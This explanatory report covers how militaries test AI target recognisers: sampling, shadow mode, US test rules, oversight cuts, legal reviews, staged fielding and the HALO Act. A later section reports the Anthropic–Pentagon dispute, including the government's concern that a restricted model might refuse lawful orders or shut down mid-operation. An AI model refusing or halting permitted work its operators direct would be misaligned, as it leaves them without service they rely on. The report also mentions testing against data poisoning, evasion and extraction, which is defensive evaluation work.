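Suppose the recogniser's confidence scores imply an error rate of 2 per cent over 10,000 vehicles. Analysts check 400 of them and find that the recogniser got 5 per cent wrong, while its scores for those 400 implied 3 per cent. The estimate for all 10,000 is then 2 + (5 − 3) = 4 per cent. Methods that use no true labels have to assume that the confidence scores are accurate. That assumption can fail badly, as it did with the Air Force recogniser described earlier, which was confident in answers that were mostly wrong.

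The checked cases need to be a random sample, which a force will rarely get without planning for it. Analysts are more likely to check vehicles the aircraft attacked, and those checks can reveal lorries labelled "armoured" but not armoured vehicles labelled "lorry". If 1 per cent of 9,600 "lorry" labels are wrong, 96 armoured vehicles went unreported, and a random check of 300 of those labels would find about three. Some pictures will be too poor for anyone to identify the vehicle, and leaving them out will probably make the error rate look too low.

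A force can also collect evidence in shadow mode, where a component runs on real inputs but has no influence on the system. A new version of the recogniser could run on crewed aircraft while people continue to identify the targets. *CUBICS* (2026) is a framework for keeping such evidence separate for each situation, with an explicit measure of uncertainty. The usual formulas for r correct results and s wrong ones are

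belief = r/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

After 998 correct labels and no errors in clear air, belief in the component is 0.998 and uncertainty is 0.002. After eight correct labels and no errors in haze, belief is 0.8 and uncertainty is 0.2, so the force can see where it has little evidence. But results from shadow mode may be better than those after fielding, because an enemy has no reason to adapt to a component that has never affected an attack.

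Helmer and colleagues expect that when monitoring reveals a problem, testing may have to take place quickly and in theatre. A unit might capture a new camouflage net, put it over an armoured vehicle and fly past it 29 times. If the recogniser detects the vehicle every time, the unit can claim a miss rate below 10 per cent for that net in those conditions, provided the passes count as independent. That would be enough to rule out the possibility that the net usually defeats the recogniser. It would provide very little evidence about civilian lorries, and it could not renew an expired claim of one error in 1,000. Until a full retest is complete, the commander would have to restrict the recogniser's use or accept an unmeasured risk.

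## What do governments require, and what do weapons programmes test?

A commander who keeps using the vehicle recogniser after its test results have expired may be breaking a rule or only ignoring advice. In the United States, which publishes more about such tests than most countries, this depends on whether the time limit is in policy or in guidance. The Department of Defense's test policies require particular actions, while its test guidance is generally optional, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

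| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | January 2023 | Binding |
| Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing | December 2024 | Binding |
| Six tenets of "responsible AI" | May 2021 | Memorandum, weaker than a department instruction |
| Test frameworks from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office | 2024 | Advice |
| Two guidebooks on developmental testing | February and September 2025 | Advice |

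### The recogniser under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target, so the same software may be used in both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. If a crew member approves each vehicle before the attack, the aircraft carrying the recogniser is semi-autonomous. If the crew sends it to a stretch of road to attack any armoured vehicle it finds, it is autonomous, because choosing a general class of targets does not count as selecting a target.

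Both kinds of weapon need realistic developmental and operational tests, whichever acquisition route the programme takes. The tests must show that the weapon works "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a recogniser that attacks a wooden dummy has failed, even if the dummy is convincing.

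The directive requires the weapon to complete an attack within the time, area and other conditions that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator. A commander might intend conditions that testers have not covered, such as a patrol in snow, so a separate clause requires commanders to use such weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and certification. An American commander who sent the aircraft outside its declared operating envelope would therefore be breaking a rule. However, the directive sets no expiry date for test results, and on variation between runs it requires only, in general terms, that testers analyse unexpected behaviour.

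The directive also sets no failure rate. Tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as intended. Scharre (2023) noted that an earlier version had used the word "ensure", and called the new wording softer. It is also more realistic, because no number of successful trials can ensure that a weapon will never fail. But the officials who approve the weapon decide what is sufficient, and under the directive they could accept an error-free test on 29 lorries as readily as one on 2,995. The directive makes the department's research chief responsible for work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it sets none itself.

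An autonomous weapon also normally needs two rounds of senior approval. Three officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. In the second round they check, among other things, that the tests covered possible enemy actions, that developers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that the programme will monitor changes in the environment and the data.

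Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are several kinds of supervised defensive weapon, such as an interceptor that protects a staffed base from a mass of incoming drones. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but the waiver clause does not cover the basic requirement to test. A law for fiscal 2026 requires the department to tell Congress about such waivers.

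The rules on changes are harder to apply to a component that developers keep retraining. An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, but the Department of Defense does not define "substantially". Retraining the recogniser on snowy pictures so that the aircraft can fly in winter would change both the algorithm and the environment. A monthly retraining on pictures similar to the existing ones might not require a new review, even though it could change how the recogniser labels any picture. Smaller changes made after initial operational testing still need tests to confirm that critical safety features have not become worse.

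The directive also requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the weapon's autonomy software with new data. Rapid reprogramming helps against an enemy who keeps inventing disguises, but each new version has less evidence that it works.

The directive does not cover some systems, including unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon. On a plain reading, an unarmed scout aircraft could use the same recogniser to find targets for artillery without coming under these rules, and so could a command system that recommends targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and says the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons while people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is.

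### What testers must do and what they may do

The more detailed rules are in the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024; title shortened). In the manual, "must" means an action is required and "may" means it is optional. The rules differ for operating limits, deception and run-to-run variation.

Testers must define the conditions in which the system will operate, collect evidence, and explain why they expect it to perform "across the full space" of those conditions. The recogniser's seven factors have 14,400 combinations, so testers would have to rely mostly on the explanation. The manual lets each programme decide how much evidence to collect, but suggests two ways to judge the amount. Testers can measure how much the test data differ from the training data, and check whether the test data contain the same combinations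 of features as the operational environment. The second measure resembles the combinatorial coverage described earlier.

The manual also adds a fourth, independent set of data to the usual three. Developers and testers share the ordinary test set so that both score the model in the same way. Only testers have the independent set, which guards against developers fitting their model to the test. It must include new kinds of example as well as familiar ones, so testing has to cover out-of-distribution inputs. One weakness is that the independent set may contain real data, synthetic data or both. A programme could therefore comply using only simulated snow, which may differ from real snow in ways that affect the recogniser.

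The manual's strongest wording concerns deception. Live-fire testing examines whether a weapon configured for combat survives enemy action and destroys its target. For systems with AI, the manual requires this testing to include data poisoning, evasion, interrogation (querying a system to learn about it) and extraction of information. It also requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications, which are necessary for white-box attacks.

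But the manual does not specify how skilled the attackers should be, how long they should have, or whether they should know about the component's defences. A team could say it had tested evasion after trying a few published patches for an afternoon, as could a team of specialists that spent six weeks designing adaptive attacks. The directive's phrase about adaptive adversaries suggests the second kind of test, but nothing in the manual requires it.

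Variation gets the weakest treatment. The manual says that test planning "will consider" the possibility that several training runs on the same data produce different models. But that sentence is in a list headed "may include", so a programme could argue that the item is optional. The manual has no equivalent sentence about one finished model giving different outputs for the same input. The clause on compressed models, mentioned earlier, covers only one cause of different results on different chips.

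After fielding, programme managers must have a plan that lists which events will trigger further testing. The vehicle recogniser's table of expiry events would be one way to meet this requirement. Testers also have to help with monitoring, which includes promptly detecting changes in the incoming data and being able to return to an earlier version if a new one causes trouble.

All this applies mainly to components that learned from labelled examples. The manual excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It would therefore not cover a flight controller trained by trial and error in a simulator, although the directive would. A language-model agent that recommends targets may fall outside both, in which case only the department's general test policy would apply.

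### Guidebooks, frameworks and free tools

The guidebooks of February and September 2025, one on AI-enabled systems and one on autonomous systems, give more detail on test methods, including the red teams, boundary search and worst-case figures described earlier.

The advice is uneven. The September guidebook's entry on adversarial testing is short and refers readers to only one paper, from 2018. A tester who read only the entry and that paper would not learn that Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences in 2020, or that adversarial patches have been tested outdoors on real cars.

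The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) published its own test frameworks in 2024. These frameworks, which are also optional, divide the work into tests of the model, the system that contains it, the people who use it, and the whole in an operational setting.

CDAO also runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), which gives testers free software. One of its tools, DataEval, checks collections of pictures for problems such as duplicates and shifts between data sets. The Natural Robustness Toolkit alters pictures to imitate a different lens, sensor or viewing distance, so a team can see how far a recogniser's score falls before any flight. A third tool, HEART, runs adversarial attacks and builds on the IBM toolbox that DARPA's GARD programme extended.

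Testers could use these tools to find conditions in which the recogniser performs poorly and to stage digital attacks on it at little cost, but the tools do not replace range tests. Repeat runs need only a script and enough computer time. The existence of free tools doesn't show which weapons programmes use them.

### New names and a new strategy

Several of these documents refer to offices that have since moved or changed their names. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reports that in August 2025 the department placed CDAO, which had reported directly to the deputy secretary, under its research and engineering chief. Soldier Systems' *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026), a page of military technology announcements, reports that on 18 November 2026 the department renamed CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and moved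 its public resources to a new website. Existing programmes are to continue.

In January 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that puts speed first and could change test requirements. GAO reports that under this strategy responsible AI means, among other things, using models free of any usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) adds that the strategy requires CDAO to align the department's existing AI policy guidance with it. The advice from 2024 and 2025 may therefore change.

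### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine have joined the protocol. The United States and Israel have not, but the American directive requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a completed one before it is fielded.

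Lawyers need test results for this work. They ask, among other things, whether a force can direct the weapon at military targets and not at civilians. For the recogniser, the answer depends on how often it labels civilian lorries as armoured vehicles, and in which conditions. A review based only on a balanced set of pictures would miss how many false alarms the recogniser could raise on a road full of lorries.

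Article 36 does not specify how to test, what error rate is acceptable or whether a state must publish its conclusion. It is also unclear when a retrained component becomes a new weapon. The American directive covers modifications as well as purchases, which makes it harder to skip a review after retraining. However, a lawyer can do little to review a monthly update unless testers have measured what changed.

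### Britain and NATO

Britain's main document is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024 as a directive for its own staff. It covers AI throughout defence, including back-office software, with closer scrutiny where the risk is higher. Each major defence organisation has to appoint a senior officer responsible for its use of AI. This makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk, which is difficult in a system spread over many offices. But the appointment doesn't settle how many lorries the recogniser may mislabel, and the officer would face the same statistical limits as an American one.

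NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under its reliability principle, which closely resembles the American one, each application should have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout the system's life. A revised strategy in 2024 called for a network of test facilities across the alliance. NATO's members buy and field most of their own weapons, so the principles take effect mainly through national rules. A shared network would be most useful for testing image recognisers. For example, a Norwegian team could test a Spanish team's recogniser on real snow, provided both teams were willing to reveal where their recognisers fail.

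### China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine

Much less is public about how these four countries test learned components. In 2022 China proposed at United Nations talks that states ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control for the whole task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Read together, these conditions exclude from the ban any weapon that an operator can switch off. The proposal sets out no tests that an "acceptable" weapon should pass.

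Russia has argued in the same talks that existing law is enough. Outsiders learn about the components in Russian weapons largely from wreckage, which can show which software a drone carried but not which tests that software passed.

Lavender is an Israeli system that marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing intelligence officers, reported that the army had checked a sample of several hundred of the system's results, found about 90 per cent correct, and then approved its wide use. The army disputed the account and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the report is right, the sample was large enough to measure the average error, with a margin of about 3 or 4 percentage points for 300 people. But the army would have accepted that about one in ten of the people marked was marked wrongly, and the reported figure does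 not show whether errors were concentrated in particular groups or changed over time.

Ukraine tests many weapons in combat. In July 2025 its defence technology agency, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front, after which Ukrainian forces would report on the results. These trials involve a real adaptive enemy, which American rules call for and test ranges can only imitate. But they measure errors poorly, because crews often can't confirm what a drone hit, and nobody can repeat a mission in the same weather against the same enemy. A component that does well has also been shown to work only against the disguises the Russians were using at the time.

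### An independent test office with fewer people

Rules on testing have more force when somebody outside the programme checks the work. In the United States, that is mainly the job of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office. For programmes on its oversight list, it approves test plans and any departure from Manual 5000.101.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut every function that the law did not require. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives the numbers from GAO's later audit. The order reduced the office from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. By September 2025 the office had 45 posts. Its oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for several years.

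The number of programmes per civilian post therefore rose from about two to nearly four, although these figures leave out military staff. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as cancellation or the end of testing. Others left because the office decided it no longer needed to monitor them.

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, said they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know. A work stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. Expertise is especially important for learned components, because an officer who has spent years on radar jamming may not notice that a defence looked strong in a test only because the attack had no usable gradient. The office abolished two directorates, one of which had covered emerging technologies,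 while new units for cyber and space gained staff faster than most other units.

The gap is widest for programmes on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast route that skips some of the usual steps. As of February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of about 110 such efforts, although it had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. Action officers told GAO that the armed services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires.

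Programmes without this oversight may still have been tested, since the directive requires tests on every route and the services have their own test organisations. According to Defense News, GAO identified a risk of faulty systems reaching troops but no confirmed case. However, such cases would be harder to find with fewer people looking for them, and GAO worried that weapons would arrive with "undocumented" faults. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly put fast-track programmes under the office's authority, and whether the department needs its own store of test data instead of one that a contractor runs.

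GAO's December 2025 audit dealt with the older problem of testers joining programmes too late. It compared the department's policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers early, test in repeated rounds and keep asking users for feedback. These companies also use digital twins, detailed software copies of a product that engineers update along with the real one. The policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked these practices. GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the policies. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

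That audit covered weapons in general, but involving testers late causes particular problems for a learned component. If the contract does not give testers access to the training pictures and parameters, they may be unable to run white-box attacks or check the test set for near-copies of those pictures. The department's 79 largest programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. Developers could retrain a recogniser dozens of times in that period, and a single test phase at the end would examine only the last version.

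In November 2025, after GAO had sent its draft to the department, Hegseth ordered a wider reform of acquisition. The order calls for better test facilities and more adaptable testing, which fit GAO's advice. It also calls for less test oversight, which does not obviously follow from that advice.

### Ten projects

GAO's report of 14 October 2026 gives a rare view of current projects. The department had counted 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO surveyed 10 parts of the department about one project each, including automatic target recognition, surveillance and tools for tactical decisions.

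NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their projects' requirements did not align with the responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The other seven said somebody would, according to EconoTimes.

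The first answer is easy to misread, because a team that identified a risk may have tested thoroughly, and the four teams that reported none may have safe systems or may not have looked hard enough. The answer about monitoring is more worrying, because a force that does not monitor its recogniser may learn that its test results no longer apply only after a wrongful strike.

Misalignment with the tenets is harder to judge because they cover oversight, verification, monitoring and cooperation with allies, so a requirement could fit them poorly and still demand a good test of operating limits. The tenets are also not orders. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, told NPR that the memo was "not a department instruction" but something the department had signalled people should implement. Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to implement it, and some projects were at an early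 stage.

Ten projects are also too few to describe the rest, and GAO warned against generalising from them. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three "don't know" answers out of 10 would be compatible with a true share across all projects of anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent. The officials answered between June and August 2025, before the new strategy, so their projects may have improved or got worse since.

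The survey is stronger evidence about support for project teams. Officials told GAO that more access to people who know the guidelines would help them. The division that is supposed to provide that access had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. A council meant to settle problems between offices did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. In April 2026, CDAO's records listed 29 of 64 planned tasks for responsible AI as unfinished. GAO recommended that the department give the council a clear charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed, but had done neither by 22 October.

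### Rules, advice and public evidence

The table compares the American rules with the tests that have some public record. If nothing is public about a fielded weapon with a learned component, the last column includes work on related systems.

| Test | Required | Advised | Publicly shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Evidence across the full range of conditions; independent data with unfamiliar examples | Boundary search and varied simulation | Project Maven's recognition rates, with a lower one for snow but no false-alarm rates; no complete operating envelope |
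| Deliberate deception | Work against adaptive adversaries; evasion and data poisoning in live-fire tests | Repeated attacks as knowledge grows; red teams after fielding | Research trials of patches and camouflage; DARPA's plans to attack a ground vehicle and a drone; no attack results for a fielded weapon |
| Variation between runs | Unclear, and at most a duty to consider differences between training runs | Separate figures for average and worst-case performance | Repeat runs of language models on civilian questions; none for a weapon |

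The requirements are strictest for deception, where there is the least public evidence from weapons. Secrecy, rather than neglect, could explain the lack of evidence. A force that published which disguises fooled its recogniser, or the visibility at which the recogniser stops working, would be showing the enemy how to defeat it. Manual 5000.101 also covers programmes under special access controls, whose results outsiders will not see. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell whether a programme has run all the tests in the table or none of them.

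Secrecy is a less convincing reason for the lack of published results on run-to-run variation. An enemy would gain little from learning that a recogniser gave identical labels in 2,000 repeat runs on its own computer. The results are more likely missing because no rule clearly requires such a test, though a programme may have run one and seen no reason to publish.

Some useful facts about deception tests could also be made public without exposing a weakness, such as how many specialists attacked the component, for how long, and whether they had its parameters. DOT&E's annual reports have given comparable facts for years, including the live-shot counts cited earlier for the Small Diameter Bomb II and the Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. In August 2026, a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026) objected that the reports had recently disappeared from DOT&E's website.

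## Must testing be complete before deployment?

American policy requires realistic tests before a force fields a weapon, but officials decide how much evidence is enough. People disagree about whether a force may start using a weapon while that evidence is still limited, and the answer may depend on the weapon. One example is the uncrewed aircraft with the vehicle recogniser, flying over a road full of civilian lorries. Another is an interceptor on a warship in open sea, which fires automatically at incoming missiles while a sailor supervises. Navies have used automatic guns of this kind since about 1980, but a new version could use a learned component to tell missiles from other objects in the air.

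### Tests as a legal precondition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, holds that a force may not use a weapon whose effects it cannot predict. In 2021 it urged states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. In 2023 the UN secretary-general joined the ICRC in calling for a treaty.

The argument for testing first starts from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which prohibits attacks with a weapon that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. Attackers must also do everything feasible to check that a target is military. A commander who does not know how often the recogniser mislabels lorries as armoured vehicles cannot judge whether an attack would meet these rules. On this view, the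 lawfulness of an attack depends partly on test results, so a force must have them before it attacks.

Critics can reply that the protocol sets no error rate, and that the effects of an attack depend on the place as well as the weapon. The ICRC accepts the second point and recommends limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and to situations without civilians. An incoming missile is a military target wherever it is, so the interceptor in open sea could meet the ICRC's standard with much less testing than the recogniser would need over a busy road.

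### Fielding first and improving in use

The opposing view is that a weapon still being tested protects nobody, and that soldiers will find its faults faster than testers do. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of defense, supports this view. According to NPR, he said in a speech at SpaceX in January 2026 that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". His AI strategy from the same month calls for an "AI-first" force.

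An official account published by Air University quotes Hegseth as promising to blow up barriers to "test and evaluation". That could mean removing tests or removing whatever delays them. He also set up a "barrier removal SWAT team" that can waive requirements not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101 are department policy, so on a plain reading the team could waive much of what they require, but not tests required by statute.

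The pressure for speed has grown since then. Hegseth wants a new command for autonomous warfare, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a plan for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Ukraine has a stronger case than the United States for fielding weapons before testing is complete, because it is fighting off an invasion. If an interceptor would stop five drones a month, each of which would have killed two people, fielding it six months early would save 60 lives. Early fielding would be worthwhile unless faults that the tests would have removed killed more than 60 people.

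That is unlikely for the interceptor in open sea. The main risk is to friendly or civilian aircraft that share its airspace. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

Nobody can do the same calculation for the recogniser without test results. After an error-free test on 29 lorries, it could still falsely label about 1,000 of the 10,000 lorries on the road as "armoured". After an error-free test on 2,995 lorries, that number falls to about ten.

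### Narrow uses first

Staged fielding is a compromise in which a force starts with uses where an error does little harm, and demands more evidence before each more dangerous use. The table shows how this might work for the recogniser.

| Use | What a wrong label could do | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode on crewed aircraft | Nothing, because nobody acts on it | A basic score on locked pictures |
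| Crew approves each attack, in areas with few civilians | Cause a wrongful strike if the crew misses the error | 299 lorries with no errors; exercises with planted errors |
| Crew approves each attack, on busy roads | The same, but with many more chances | 2,995 lorries with no errors; attacks by specialists |
| Aircraft attacks without approval | Cause a wrongful strike directly | 2,995 lorries with no errors in each major condition; free play by opposing teams |

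*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, makes several recommendations that would help to build a ladder like this one, though it does not propose one itself. The institute wants the Department of Defense to list the characteristics that make a system hard to assure, so that programmes with them can get extra resources and oversight early, when errors are cheapest to fix. It also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, and it wants testers and operators to keep revising the performance measures together as plans for the system change.

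CNAS recommends that the department's test safety policies take account of uncrewed systems, whose failures pose a different risk to human life. An uncrewed aircraft that crashes on an empty range costs money but does not kill a pilot, so testers could reasonably accept more risk in flight and finish sooner.

Staging is weak in that good results from one stage may not hold in the next, as with shadow mode. A force under pressure may also skip a stage. If a unit is losing crews and a change of settings would let its aircraft attack without approval, its commander will be tempted to make the change before the evidence is ready. Someone outside the unit therefore has to control each step.

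### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 the American government and Anthropic disagreed partly over whether Anthropic's model, Claude, was reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic had supplied Claude to defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Department of War asked the company in autumn 2025 to drop its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

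Anthropic objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly on grounds of reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, wrote that frontier AI systems, the most advanced general models, are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He supported partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making the models more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

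This is close to the case for staged fielding, except that the supplier decides when the next stage may begin. The public statement contains no test results and no failure rate at which Anthropic would change its mind, so outsiders cannot check the judgement.

The government replied that the armed forces, not a company, should decide how to use what they buy. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred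 defence contractors from doing business with the company.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August 2026 the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. It found that the usage policy was only a contract term, which Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

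Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, two judges had suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify the designation. Both sides were therefore worried about unpredictability. Anthropic thought the models too unpredictable to choose targets, and the government feared that unpredictable models with restrictions might stop working in battle. Tests could address both concerns, for example by measuring how often a model refuses a lawful order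 in a realistic exercise.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

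The dispute is about a possible future use. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the department was not publicly known, as of April 2026, to have any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. Anthropic's judgement is about large general models like Claude, so it is not evidence for or against a small vehicle recogniser or a ship's interceptor, which need their own tests.

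### Bills in Congress

Existing law mostly requires the department to report to Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department must notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09 and report each year until 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on how the department uses AI models or how reliable those models must be.

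Several senators want to go further. A bill that Elissa Slotkin announced in March would require a human to decide "when and how" to launch autonomous weapons (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Mark Kelly added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the annual defence bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision will bind the department only if both chambers pass a version of the bill that contains it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated 8 December, includes a section on standards for networked autonomous weapons that defend against small drones.

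The most detailed proposal on testing is the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, which Adam Schiff introduced in June. It would require realistic developmental and operational tests of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to recommend or engage targets. The requirement would cover every acquisition route, whether or not DOT&E oversees the programme, so programmes could no longer avoid the tests by taking the fast route. The tests would have to include adaptive adversaries and "realistic civilian presence". Because these requirements would be statutory, Hegseth's team could not waive them.

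The bill would treat the two example weapons differently. The interceptor would not need senior review if it defended a crewed ship under human supervision and attacked only objects. If a human also had too little time to authorise each shot, and no death or serious injury was foreseeable, most of the bill's design rules would not apply either, but the testing requirements still would. The interceptor would need senior review if its engagement zone included a densely populated area. Officials would then have to certify that it can distinguish military from civilian objects, so a ship that sails into a busy port might need approval that it did not need in the open sea.

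An aircraft that attacks whatever the recogniser labels "armoured vehicle" would need senior approval before development and again before fielding. If it lost contact with its crew, it could not select new targets.

Like the directive, the HALO Act sets no failure rate or minimum number of trials, so it could guarantee that a test takes place but not that the test is strict enough. Its rule for weapons already in use may be too blunt. Within a year of the act becoming law, the secretary would have to review them all and immediately stop using any that he could not certify, which could disarm a ship in a war zone because of missing paperwork. The bill also calls for him to justify any "continued use" of such weapons, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate stop.

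### How far the main arguments reach

No weapon is ever fully tested, as supporters of early fielding point out. This is a good answer to anyone who demands complete testing, but neither the ICRC nor the American directive demands it, and the argument cannot show how much testing is enough. It works best for weapons whose behaviour between test points follows from physics, such as an interceptor missile in flight. Physics does not predict how the interceptor's learned component will behave between test points, but few kinds of object fly near a ship in open sea, and testers can fly most of them past it. They cannot test a component against everything that might drive along a road.

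People also make mistakes, some of them terrible. In July 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A machine that makes fewer mistakes than people in the same job would save lives, but a force has to test both to know whether the machine makes fewer. Human error therefore justifies setting a realistic pass mark, but it doesn't justify skipping the test.

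The case for complete testing before deployment is stronger at sea, because a person may have no time to decide. A missile that appears over the horizon 27 kilometres away and flies at 900 metres a second arrives in 30 seconds. An aircraft crew over a road can often circle and look again. A software mistake also spreads further than a tired crew's misjudgement of one lorry, because every aircraft with the same version of the recogniser is likely to misjudge that type of lorry.

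Some people argue that testing is dispensable because an opponent will not wait. Gregory Allen, who helped to write the US military's AI policy, told Lee that Russia is willing to introduce AI faster because it cares much less about civilian casualties and friendly fire. An opponent's speed is a good reason to hurry with an interceptor, which counters weapons that the enemy is already firing. It is a weaker reason to hurry with the recogniser, since a force that obeys the laws of war cannot accept civilian deaths in order to move faster. Fielding the recogniser early also gives the enemy more time to study it and perhaps recover a copy from a crash.

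Running the tests may not take long. Replaying 3,000 short recordings, for example, takes less than a day. Collecting and labelling the recordings takes much longer, but developers can start while they are still building the aircraft.

The claim that combat yields better data is partly right, because only combat includes a real enemy. The interceptor's combat data are also easy to interpret, because the ship's sensors record each engagement and the crew knows within seconds whether the missile got through. But the recogniser's crew, like the crews in Ukraine's trials, often could not confirm what they had hit.

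Users may see that a weapon is failing but be unable to tell why. American submarines entered the Second World War with the Mark 14 torpedo, which the US Navy had hardly tested with live warheads. Captains reported failures for months, and ordnance officials blamed the crews. In June 1942 a submarine in Australia fired torpedoes through a fishing net, and the holes showed that they were running about three metres too deep. The Navy did not correct the last of the main faults until autumn 1943, after further trials. It took controlled tests to find the causes, and by then crews had spent almost two years attacking ships with torpedoes that often failed.
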